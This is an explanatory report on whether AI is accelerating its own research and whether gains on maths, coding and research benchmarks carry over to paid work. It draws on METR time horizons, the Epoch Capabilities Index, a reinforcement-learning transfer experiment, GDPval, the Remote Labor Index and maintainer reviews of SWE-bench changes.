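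| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumed human cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120, so the horizon's absolute value is not very informative by itself. Comparing models on the same problem is more reliable, although even the ranking of these two models reverses when the assumed human cost is low.

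The Decoder notes that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, and that Anthropic says Opus 5 needs 26% fewer steps for similar performance. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR accepts that its set-up wasted money on them. But lower costs alone probably wouldn't move the horizon much, because the gains had flattened out. To move it much, a newer model would have to find improvements that the older ones could not find at any price. If agents' returns stopped falling faster than people's, the horizon would no longer exist. METR regards this as a sign of automated AI R&D if it happens across all frontier research.

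The measure covers only agents working alone on problems with a score. Suites such as RE-Bench and MLE-Bench have the same limit. As MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) observes, they ask agents to improve a fixed metric, so they leave out the choice of hypothesis. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues removed the fixed metric and gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome. Two papers are a tiny sample, and an author may be a harsh judge of a rival answer. Still, the agents in these trials completed the part of the work that bounded tests reward without producing research that the original authors would accept.

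### From a fourfold uplift to a threshold

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI, on projects they would have taken on anyway. Limiting the estimate to those projects is useful because it excludes work like the 800 fixes. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's survey of technical workers gave estimates of 1.4 to 2 times.

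Surveys of this kind are easy to get wrong. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also criticised the report's argument for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating it completely.

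Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold estimate to ask whether research is already accelerating by itself. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × research effort gained per ECI point × ECI points gained per unit of ln A > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, A, divided by the growth rate of research effort, which combines people, experiments and AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple every year, so the return is ln(3)/ln(3), or 1. Across past models, each 2.7-fold increase in training compute (one unit of its natural logarithm) has come with about 6.5 more points on the ECI. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The threshold is then 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort for each point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach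 the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the real figure, they start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI clearly helped engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. If research effort rose fourfold over those 16 points, the gain per point is:

ln(4)/16 = 0.087, or about 9%

The logarithm is used because the gains compound. Sixteen successive gains of 9% produce about a fourfold increase. Research effort would have had to rise almost twelvefold to meet the threshold over the same distance.

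In a note for METR, two of the co-authors describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. Changing one assumption at a time shows how loose it is. The fivefold growth in effort and the late surge in the last row are made up for illustration.

| Assumption | Threshold per point | Estimated gain per point | Above the threshold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As published | 15% | 9% | No |
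| The true uplift is 2x | 15% | 4% | No |
| The 4x applies only to labour, a third of research cost | 15% | 3% | No |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% | Yes |
| Research effort grows fivefold a year | 23% | 9% | No |
| Uplift rose from 1.5x to 4x over the last six points | 15% | 16% | Yes |

The third row probably corrects the most serious simplification. Staff estimated their own output, but research effort also includes experiments, and a person who works four times as fast does not get four times as many chips to run them on. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If, in line with that share, a 1% rise in labour raises total research effort by about a third of 1%, a fourfold rise in labour multiplies effort by 4 to the power of one third, or about 1.6.

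The assumed rate of algorithmic progress is the assumption most likely to reverse the conclusion. The tripling comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, while a 2026 estimate for the whole of training is tenfold a year. Using the tenfold estimate halves the threshold. If the fourfold figure also applies only to labour, the gain of 3% is again well below the threshold of 7%.

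Research effort may also have grown more than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If algorithms did not improve correspondingly faster, research was yielding less per unit of effort, and the threshold should be higher. Cunningham and colleagues kept the threefold figure because nobody outside the laboratories knows how much of total spending that share represents.

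The slope of 6.5 points comes from differences in compute. Algorithms could have a stronger or weaker effect, especially if they keep favouring large training runs. A gain of 9% would be enough only if the slope were at least about 11.5 points. The models also differ, since staff gave the fourfold estimate for Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the distance to Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain would meet the threshold only if it came from nine points or fewer.

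The last row of the table is about the use of an average. The 9% figure is the average gain per point over more than a year, but the condition depends on the gain from the next point. In the invented example, the first ten points add about 4% each and the last six about 16% each, so research has crossed the threshold even though the average is 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably increasing, so their result is weaker evidence about late 2026 than about the period it covers.

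They also suggest a way to estimate the gain without asking staff. A laboratory can get more AI research done by running more copies of a model or by using a better one. Older estimates imply that one more ECI point is worth about as much as 15–30% more copies. If the laboratory spends its money efficiently, the percentage gain in total research effort is that figure multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI. For a 15% gain, running AI would have to take up about half of research spending at the upper estimate and slightly more than all of it at the lower one. Laboratories don't publish this share, so outsiders would learn more from one laboratory's figure than from another staff survey.

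### The pace of progress itself

Faster AI progress would be the most direct evidence, but it comes late because it shows up only in finished models. Anthropic notes that the length of task AI can complete now doubles about every four months, down from every seven. But staff numbers at frontier laboratories also grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. AI's help with research could explain only the gain that remains after subtracting the effects of added people and chips.

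In the spring of 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. He warned that one striking result might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that developers couldn't sustain. The Opus 5.5 system card's finding that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress fits this view. It also fits the staff survey better than it first appears. If labour is a third of research effort, a fourfold uplift raises total effort only about 1.6 times, and if progress is proportional to effort, the pace rises by the same factor, which is less than a doubling.

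In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), technology writer Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on its own real research tasks as flat. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's claim to have an automated research intern, but both could be right if the system handles more of the well-defined work while still failing at the hard problems. Similarly, in the system cards that Cunningham and colleagues reviewed, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but solved few complex debugging problems.

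A flat trend cannot rule out an acceleration that has only just begun. Burtsev therefore recommends estimating two things over successive development cycles: how much each improvement raises later research productivity, and how quickly further progress gets harder. Laboratories could experiment by randomly varying how much labour and compute teams get, though Cunningham and colleagues expect this to be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers say that twice the researchers on the same chips would add only 10% to progress, then making every researcher four times as productive should add only about 20%, since it is like doubling their number twice.

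## Testing whether the gain reaches other kinds of task

A laboratory's new model may be much better at tuning training code but no better at settling insurance claims. Researchers have two main ways to find out how far such a gain spreads. They can train a model on one kind of task and test it on another, or they can compare the scores of many released models to see whether those that do well on one benchmark also do well on the rest. Training experiments can show cause and effect, but few people outside the big laboratories can afford to run them on large models. The scores of released models cover the strongest systems, but they make it hard to tell whether a model does well on several benchmarks because one skill carried over or because the company trained it in several skills at the same time.

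### Training on one kind of task and testing on another

Much of the recent progress in maths and coding comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. On a verifiable task, a simple program can score the model's final answer by comparing it with the known one. A request for holiday advice has no known answer, so developers use a reward model, a second AI system that has learned from many human judgements which answers people prefer.

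Comparing a maths-trained model with a conversation-trained one doesn't show what causes the difference, because both the prompts and the scoring have changed. *Where and What to Reward* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varied the two separately. The experiments mainly used Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model with 4 billion parameters that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Each run used 5,000 prompts and took about three hours on a machine with eight GPUs. The maths prompts were competition problems. The web prompts were questions with known answers, mostly in science and engineering. The chat prompts, such as a request for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong, had no known answers.

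The table shows some of the results, in per cent. AlpacaEval 2 measures conversation by having an AI judge compare a model's answers to everyday requests with those of GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. The score is the model's win rate, corrected for answer length.

| Prompts and scoring | Maths (MATH500) | Coding (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
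| Maths, checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Web, checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Web, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on maths with a checker raised the coding score by 24 points, about as much as chat training did, even though the maths prompts contained almost no programming. This fits Cunningham and colleagues' guess that a narrow acceleration would spread to easily checked work in general.

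On conversation, by contrast, maths training with a checker scored 31.3 points below chat training with a reward model. Keeping the maths problems but switching to the reward model closed only 4.4 points of the gap. Replacing the maths problems with chat prompts closed the other 26.9. More checkable data didn't close the gap either. General-Reasoner-4B, an earlier model of the same size, learned from 46 times as many web questions and scored 30.3.

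Even so, maths training raised the conversation score from 4.3 to 29.9, a gain 45% as large as the gain from chat training. Much of that rise probably came from the base model learning to answer like an assistant at all, so it isn't good evidence that nearly half the benefit transfers. On a second conversation test, about a quarter of the base model's answers ran on until they hit the length limit, compared with only 3% after maths training.

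The results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which already follows instructions, support this explanation. Maths training with a checker raised its conversation score only from 20.8 to 23.3, while chat training raised it to 35.1. Maths training also raised its HumanEval score by less than two points, or about three more problems out of 164, though the model gained five points on another coding test. Frontier models also follow instructions already, so in that respect they resemble the Llama model more than the Qwen base model.

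Some of the coding gain may have a similar cause. Before maths training, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 32.9 on HumanEval, far below the 4-billion version, and afterwards it scored 87.2. The larger model is unlikely to have been so much worse at programming, so part of the jump probably came from learning to submit code in a usable form. Yin and colleagues checked for this in maths and mostly ruled it out. Badly formatted answers were rare from the start, and reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 19.6%.

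The conversation scores also depend on the judge. According to the first judge, the chat-trained 4-billion model beat GPT-4 Turbo 61% of the time. According to a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, it won 22% of the time and the maths-trained model 9%. The chat-trained model stayed ahead, but its lead over the maths-trained model shrank from 31 points to 13. The test also resembles the training, because both reward answers that readers tend to like, so the scores don't show whether an answer was useful to the person who asked.

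If a shrinking share of the gain on checkable tasks carried over to conversation (a negative superelasticity), conversation scores would flatten while maths scores kept rising. In the maths run with a checker, both had nearly flattened after a third of the training, so that run provides little evidence either way.

Commercial developers can combine the two kinds of training. When Yin and colleagues mixed maths and chat prompts in equal parts and scored both with the reward model, the maths score stayed at 78.6 and conversation reached 54.0. When they trained in two stages, the order mattered. Maths training after chat training cut the conversation score from 61.2 to 52.2, so a laboratory that keeps adding checkable training could lose some quality elsewhere.

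Good conversation was easy to train here because a reward model already existed that encoded a large number of human judgements. Even a version with 3 billion parameters instead of 8 billion brought the conversation score to 54.0. Nobody has a comparable collection of judgements about how to schedule a building site.

All these runs used small models that answered a single message. Yin and colleagues leave long tasks, in which an agent takes many steps, to future work. In a more relevant experiment, researchers would start with a large model that already works as an assistant and train it only on AI research tasks with automatic scores. At several points during training, they would test the model on jobs such as processing claims files and have experienced staff judge the work. The results would show how much the model's performance on those jobs improves for each gain in research skill,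 and whether that improvement shrinks as training continues.

### How the ECI fits one score to many benchmarks

For the largest models, outsiders have to rely mostly on published scores. The method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and it predicts the model's score as:

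score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 2, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 12%. The curve is nearly flat far above or below the difficulty, so a test that is much too easy or too hard gives little information about a model's capability.

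Benchmarks can be placed on a single scale if some models have been tested on more than one of them. Suppose model X was tested on an easy benchmark and a medium one, and model Y on the medium benchmark and a hard one. Their scores on the medium benchmark put X and Y on the same scale, and their other scores then place the easy and hard benchmarks on it. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covered about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. They used a computer to search for the values of C, D and α that brought the predictions closest to the real scores.

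The units are arbitrary, because adding 5 to every C and every D leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling every C and D while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The published ECI uses the same approach with different units.

A single number per model cannot show that a model is strong in one field and weak in another. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this but use one number for simplicity. It works fairly well: on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, its predictions accounted for 71% of the variation on average. One exception was SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which includes images, Gemini models did better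 than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google aim for different strengths.

A narrow gain can therefore raise the index without much improvement elsewhere. Suppose an index averages ten equally weighted benchmarks, six of them in maths and coding. If a new model improves by 1 unit on those six and by 0.2 on the other four, the index rises by about 0.7. Someone who took that figure as the gain outside maths and coding would overestimate it more than threefold. The separate scores would show the imbalance, but only for work that has a benchmark.

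### Whether economic benchmarks measure something separate

Some newer benchmarks imitate paid work. If they measure an ability that academic tests don't, a model could improve on academic tests without improving on them. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, looked for such an ability in a July 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The snapshot covered 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting). Four of the benchmarks were economic, including GDPval, which uses professional tasks, and a test of customer service in banking. Only 96 configurations had scores on all 12 benchmarks, and the main results are based on those.

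Zhu first used factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain the correlations among many scores. One factor is enough if the same models lead on everything, but the analysis should need a second if the models that lead on exams don't also lead on work-like tasks.

Zhu's analysis supported only one factor. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. Zhu had decided in advance to keep a factor only if its eigenvalue, a measure of how much variation it captures, was larger than random data of the same size would usually produce. The first factor's eigenvalue was 9.53, well above the threshold of 1.79, but the second's was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. When Zhu forced the analysis to produce three factors, all four economic benchmarks grouped together, but the three factors were strongly correlated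 with one another.

Zhu then hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81%. The improvement is small but statistically clear, so the scores contain some information that a single index loses. When Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, the average did better than the three factors, although those methods were less accurate overall.

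This second result does not show that economic work needs a separate ability. On average, the three factors improved predictions slightly more for the eight other benchmarks than for the four economic ones. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three were still among the predictors, so, as Zhu points out, hiding all four at once would be a sharper test.

### Why correlated scores are not evidence of transfer

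When a new AI model is released, its scores on different kinds of task can rise together even if none of the skills helps the others. This is because a new model usually has more compute and data behind it, along with extra training in coding, conversation and office tasks. Similarly, a full-time decathlete will usually beat an amateur at both the javelin and the hurdles, but another month of javelin practice may not improve anyone's hurdling.

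In Zhu's results, a model's release date accounts for about half the variation in the main factor. Removing the effect of date from every score cut that factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, though with so few models the true drop could be zero. Adjusting for date also can't remove differences between companies that release models in the same month, since a richer company can train its models more on every kind of task.

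Yin and colleagues' experiment shows that the correlation can disappear when researchers deliberately vary the training. Across their eight reinforcement learning runs on the 4-billion model, the maths scores were all between 77.6 and 81.0 while the conversation scores ranged from 29.9 to 61.2, so the maths score of one of these models would hardly help predict its conversation score.

The correlations among released models therefore reflect the mix of training that companies have chosen so far. If companies begin to put much more effort into AI research tasks than into anything else, those correlations could no longer hold just when people most want to rely on them.

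An analyst could still get a warning from published scores by taking models released before, say, January 2026, fitting a formula that predicts their economic scores from their maths and coding scores, and applying it to later models. If the later models keep scoring below the prediction on economic tasks, gains in maths and coding are carrying over less than they did. Developers might unintentionally hide the shortfall by training on tasks that resemble the economic benchmarks.

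### What the test set-up can add

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that presents the task, manages what the model can remember and carries out its actions. Suppose a benchmark consists of puzzles without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. A model might solve 60% of them in a plain harness that treats every company's models alike, and 95% in a harness that its developer has tuned.

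The model is the same in both tests, so the extra 35 points come from adapting the harness. Only the 60% can fairly be compared with other models' scores in the plain harness.

A change of harness can therefore look like a large gain in ability. If a model takes a coding test in its developer's own harness and an office test in a plain one, its coding skill will seem not to transfer. Mixing harnesses could just as easily make a skill seem to transfer when it doesn't. Zhu's leaderboard mostly avoids this problem by using one harness for every model, but the outside scores that Ho and colleagues collected come from many set-ups.

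Running both the tuned and the plain harness on a range of unrelated tasks would help show whether the 95% is misleading. If the tuned harness also helps with claims files and legal research, the plain harness understates what the model can do at work. If each kind of job needs its own harness, someone has to build each one, and there may be none for a small insurer.

### The dispute over research skill

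The scenario AI 2027, published in April 2025, relies heavily on transfer. In it, AI takes over coding in early 2027 and becomes far better than the best people at every cognitive task within about a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, divide that year into steps. The last step goes from an AI that is vastly better than the best humans at AI research to one that is vastly better than the best humans at everything. They estimate that people working without AI help would need 95 years for this step, with an 80% range from 2.4 years to a million. They expect the AI that starts the step to speed up progress 250-fold, which would cut 95 years to about four and a half months.

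The result depends heavily on how much of the work a datacentre can't speed up. If 5% of those 95 years is spent waiting for results from the outside world, the step takes about five years instead of a few months. Running trials in thousands of workplaces at once would help, but it wouldn't shorten a trial that needs a year to show a result.

The AI Futures Project has followed AI 2027 with a more careful model. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier version did, and described its translation from research ability to general ability as "very rough". It also does not treat data shortages separately. Lifland's overall view in December 2025 was that general superintelligence had a 30% chance of following automated coding within a year, and a 60% chance within three years.

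One reason to expect transfer is that AI research involves long projects. In the AXRP episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that when the team started writing, Kokotajlo thought AI systems were already very good at most things except tasks with many steps. An AI that can run months of research has to notice when it is stuck and abandon a bad plan, and those skills are useful in nearly any office. A second reason is that automated researchers might find the kind of learning method that Cunningham and colleagues describe, which needs very few examples.

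Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automating AI research is not enough. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed starts from the premise that AI systems get good at what they practise. One company that sells training tasks has described an engineer spending a week on each task to fix a single failure in a leading model, which would be odd if skills spread easily.

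Reed adds that for most jobs, models have nothing to practise on. The internet is full of finished code, but for other work it mostly has descriptions and advice, so training on it is like learning chess from commentary without seeing the games. A method that lets a model learn a hundred times more from each example doesn't help when there are no examples. Reed admits that the claim about the data that companies hold is partly a guess.

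Reed does not think simulated practice solves the problem either. If an AI in a datacentre redesigned its successor to run better restaurants, it could check whether the redesign had worked only with a test that it could learn to game. In a market, the information needed for that check may not even exist yet, because people reveal what they want only when someone offers it to them. Reed accepts that superintelligence is possible, but he expects general ability to come from putting AI to work across the economy, which is slow and expensive.

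This argument is weak where it relies on the week of engineering behind each training task, because automated researchers could do that work in bulk. Reed's best reply is that somebody first has to see the model fail at a real job and know what success would have looked like. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge a similar difficulty within AI research, where it is hard to tell which ideas were good. They answer that much of coding has the same problem, because no test fully captures whether code is clean, secure and faithful to what a scientist wanted. Whatever method solves the problem in coding may therefore also work for research.

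The two sides disagree most directly about learning on the job. The AI 2027 side holds that the lack of claims data in the datacentre matters little if the system can learn from its first few dozen claims. Reed replies that nobody can develop such a learning method, or tell a good one from a bad one, without a wide range of real problems to try it on. That seems too strong, because a laboratory could develop the method on some fields and test it on others it had kept hidden, such as an unfamiliar programming language or a branch of biology. Success there would be evidence of general learning, though the ability might not extend to work that depends on dealing with people.

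Yin and colleagues' results support Reed's argument in one respect, since a much larger supply of checkable questions did not produce good conversation. But they also suggest that the economy need not be involved at every step. The chat-trained model improved without any contact with customers, because the reward model already contained human judgements. Where an expert can recognise good work by looking at it, a laboratory might need only a stock of expert opinions. Reed's argument is stronger where nobody can tell whether an idea is good until it is tried, as with a new restaurant or a drone design for a war.

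Someone who expects general learning would predict fast progress on puzzles that come without instructions, even in a plain harness. Such progress would only partly support the AI 2027 side, because developers can train their models on puzzles of the same format, and because a puzzle's rules, unlike the behaviour of customers and competitors, stay the same while the player works them out.

It would count against Reed's view if a model given only extra coding and AI research training, with its harness unchanged, improved about as much at real office work as at coding. If research ability rose steeply over several generations while models improved at other jobs only where the developer had bought data or built practice tasks, that would count against the expectation behind AI 2027. A related measure is the number of examples a model needs to reach the standard of a competent new employee in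 an unfamiliar job. If that number fell from thousands to a few dozen, the data shortage Reed describes would matter much less, because a firm could collect that many in a week.

Outsiders can't run most of these tests, because they don't know what went into a model's training. A laboratory could run them by training two copies of a model, one of them without anything the laboratory had bought or built for a particular occupation, such as insurance work. The gap in how well the two copies do that work shows how much the special training adds. If the gap shrinks from one generation to the next while both copies improve, general methods are replacing special training. If it stays wide, each occupation will need its own data, however good the AI becomes at research.

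## Checking benchmark scores against paid work

To compare those two copies, the laboratory would first have to decide what counts as doing insurance work well. A benchmark might supply a complete claims file and give marks for calculating the right payment. A claims handler has to put that file together, follow unwritten rules and get the payment right nearly every time, without spending more on the claim than the insurer can afford.

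A good benchmark score may therefore not lead to finished work. The benchmark may cover only a small part of the job, or supply context that a worker would have to find. The system may succeed too rarely, or its work may fall short of standards that no automatic test checks. The finished job may also cost too much.

A model can score much higher on a benchmark than on paid work. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 99.1% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a software benchmark, in October 2026, according to the public leaderboards of Scale Labs, a research group at the data company Scale AI. On the same group's Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects, it matched the paid professional on only 17.9%. The two benchmarks involve different kinds of work, so the realism of the projects doesn't explain the whole 81-point gap.

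### How much of the economy the tests cover

*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 39.7% of benchmarking effort goes to topics such as maths and coding. The related occupations account for 3.5% of US jobs. An average over existing benchmarks therefore gives these fields about eleven times their weight in employment.

Their own test suite, EconEvals, starts from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of 18,796 tasks in 1,016 occupations. For each task, Wan and colleagues estimate how much time a chatbot could save the worker, which economists call exposure.

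Timing real workers on thousands of tasks would be very expensive, so Wan and colleagues use a language model to simulate interviews with workers. The model makes up an employer and some years of experience, breaks the task into steps, and estimates how long each takes. The researchers then give it a chatbot's actual answer to a relevant request, and it estimates how many minutes that kind of help would save at each step. They run the simulation three times for each task and keep the middle result. In one example, a simulated programmer needs 45 minutes to outline an algorithm and another 45 to read the existing code. The chatbot saves an estimated 25 minutes on the outline but only ten on the reading.

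Going through a task's steps changes the estimate a lot. Older methods give a language model a list of things that AI can do and ask it to rate the whole task. For taking restaurant reservations, one such method estimated a saving of 80–100%. The simulated host estimated 0–25%, because a chatbot with no connection to the restaurant's waiting list can't update it or call people when a table comes free.

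By this measure, current chatbots could save at least a quarter of the time on at least half the tasks in 46.6% of occupations. With the older kind of rating, the share is 68.7%. Wan and colleagues also compared their estimates with Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. Of the 7,159 tasks where a chatbot could save at least a quarter of the time, 79.4% had little or no Claude use.

Workers may be using AI on more than a fifth of the tasks where it would help. The records cover only one company's chatbot, Claude, and "little use" means less than 0.0025% of its work-related traffic. If that traffic were spread evenly over every task in O*NET, each would get only about 0.005%. A task from a rare occupation could easily fall below the threshold even if everyone who does it used Claude.

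The simulated workers also gave reasons why a chatbot would not save much time. The most common was physical work, followed by others such as live conversation and real-time monitoring. Apart from these general limits of chatbots, the main obstacles were private information and proprietary systems, such as a firm's own booking software. Firms could remove some of these obstacles by connecting AI to their systems, so the estimates could rise quickly even if the models did not improve.

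A trial provides direct evidence about physical work. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) randomly assigned novices to carry out laboratory tasks with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. The help produced no significant gain on the main laboratory outcome.

Wan and colleagues caution that exposure guarantees neither higher productivity nor job losses. Suppose an occupation only just qualifies as exposed, because half its tasks take 25% less time and the rest take as long as before. If every task originally took equally long, the worker saves five hours in a 40-hour week. Output rises only if the worker uses those hours to produce something that somebody wants. The estimates of minutes saved are also a language model's guesses, though the working is included.

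A simpler way to check coverage is to list how a worker in the job spends the week and mark the parts the benchmark tests. If drafting letters takes 30% of a claims handler's time and the benchmark tests only drafting, even a perfect score leaves 70% of the job untested.

### What GDPval supplies that a manager would not

OpenAI designed *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to test work that people are paid for. It covers nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within them, 44 mostly digital occupations with the largest total pay. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with files attached, and an expert's finished work. The average task takes a professional seven hours, and about five reviewers checked each one.

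For the 220 public tasks, experts from the relevant occupation rank unlabelled pieces of work. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which they judge its work at least as good as the professional's. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in the original 2025 tests, with 47.6%.

Because ties count as successes, two equally skilled professionals would score a little over 50% against each other, so 47.6% was already close to parity. But the score doesn't mean that 47.6% of the work was ready to use. An expert may prefer the better of two poor reports, or reject a usable one because the other is better. The experts also agreed with one another only 71% of the time. The score describes models from 2025, so it should not serve as an estimate of what newer ones can do.

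In GDPval, the model is spared much of the work of finding out what a job involves, because the request contains all the necessary context. The model gets one attempt, with no conversation. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out tasks that depend on personal data, proprietary software, unwritten knowledge or communication between people. Two of these exclusions match the main obstacles in EconEvals, so a model could get a near-perfect GDPval score without overcoming either.

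When Patwardhan and colleagues gave a model less context, its results got worse. A firm can run the same check by rewriting a benchmark request as a busy manager would send it, leaving out two of the files and giving the deadline but not the purpose. A capable system should notice what it lacks and ask for it. One that guesses instead may hand over a polished report that answers the wrong question. Scale Labs' HiL-Bench measures this skill. The leading model, Muse Wonder 1.0, scored 79.7%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3%.

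### Why freelance projects give a different picture

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the Remote Labor Index to test AI on whole freelance projects. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the 240 projects come from professionals on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 hours. The median price was $200, and the average was $633.

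Reviewers compare the AI's files with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good. A project counts as automated only if they decide the client would.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Origin of the tasks | Professionals wrote them from their past work | Freelancers supplied projects they had done |
| Typical results | Reports, spreadsheets, slides, legal documents | 3D models, floor plans, videos, audio, designs |
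| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| What counts as success | An expert ranks the AI's work equal or better | A reasonable client would accept the AI's work as equal or better |
| Best score in the original 2025 tests | 47.6% | 2.5% |

Both benchmarks compare the AI's work with a professional's, so a stricter definition of success probably explains only part of the difference. Project length doesn't seem to explain much either. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that runs the index with Scale Labs, found in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* that success did not fall as projects got longer. AI can take minutes to finish some coding or digital art that would take a person hours, but it fails at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music.

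The kind of work probably matters most. An agent that animates an advertisement or draws a floor plan has to use specialist software and judge by eye whether the result looks right. When the Remote Labor Index launched, 45.6% of failed projects were of amateur quality, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% had technical faults such as corrupt files; some failed in more than one way. The few early successes included report writing and data retrieval, which are much closer to GDPval's tasks. GDPval is therefore more relevant to an accountancy firm, and the Remote Labor Index to an animation studio.

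The best score on the index rose from 2.5% at launch in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026, when the Center for AI Safety tested Fable 5. By October 2026, Scale Labs listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83%.

Those two scores correspond to 51 and 50 of the 240 projects. With so few projects, chance alone could move either score by about five points. The rise since launch is far too large to be due to chance, but some of it comes from a better set-up. In the July tests, the agents had a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, a second agent that criticised drafts, and a budget of $50 a project ($150 for Fable 5), up from $30.

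In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI describes the model as state of the art in professional work. A model can be state of the art and still fail nearly four-fifths of these projects, because the term only means that it does better than other models.

The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leaves out jobs that need physical labour, direct contact with the client or a long wait for results, so its 21% score doesn't show that AI can now do 21% of freelance work. But 100% is too high a standard, since a second freelancer wouldn't always match the first.

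In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), Brand and Burnham of Epoch AI reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third benchmark, APEX-Agents. They expect AI systems to become more useful in practice as their scores improve, but think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole digital profession. For instance, a graphic designer may have to persuade a client that the brief is a mistake, and neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index tests that.

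### Standards that automatic tests miss

Automatic tests ought to work best in software, which makes METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) especially useful. SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a real problem from an open-source project and runs tests on the code it writes. In the original projects, a maintainer responsible for the shared code also had to decide whether to accept each change.

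METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, without telling them which were which. The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR treated 68% as full marks. A model whose changes they accepted 34% of the time therefore scored 50%.

Even after this correction, the acceptance scores were about 24 points below the scores from automatic tests, compared with about 35 points without it. Roughly half the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted into the projects.

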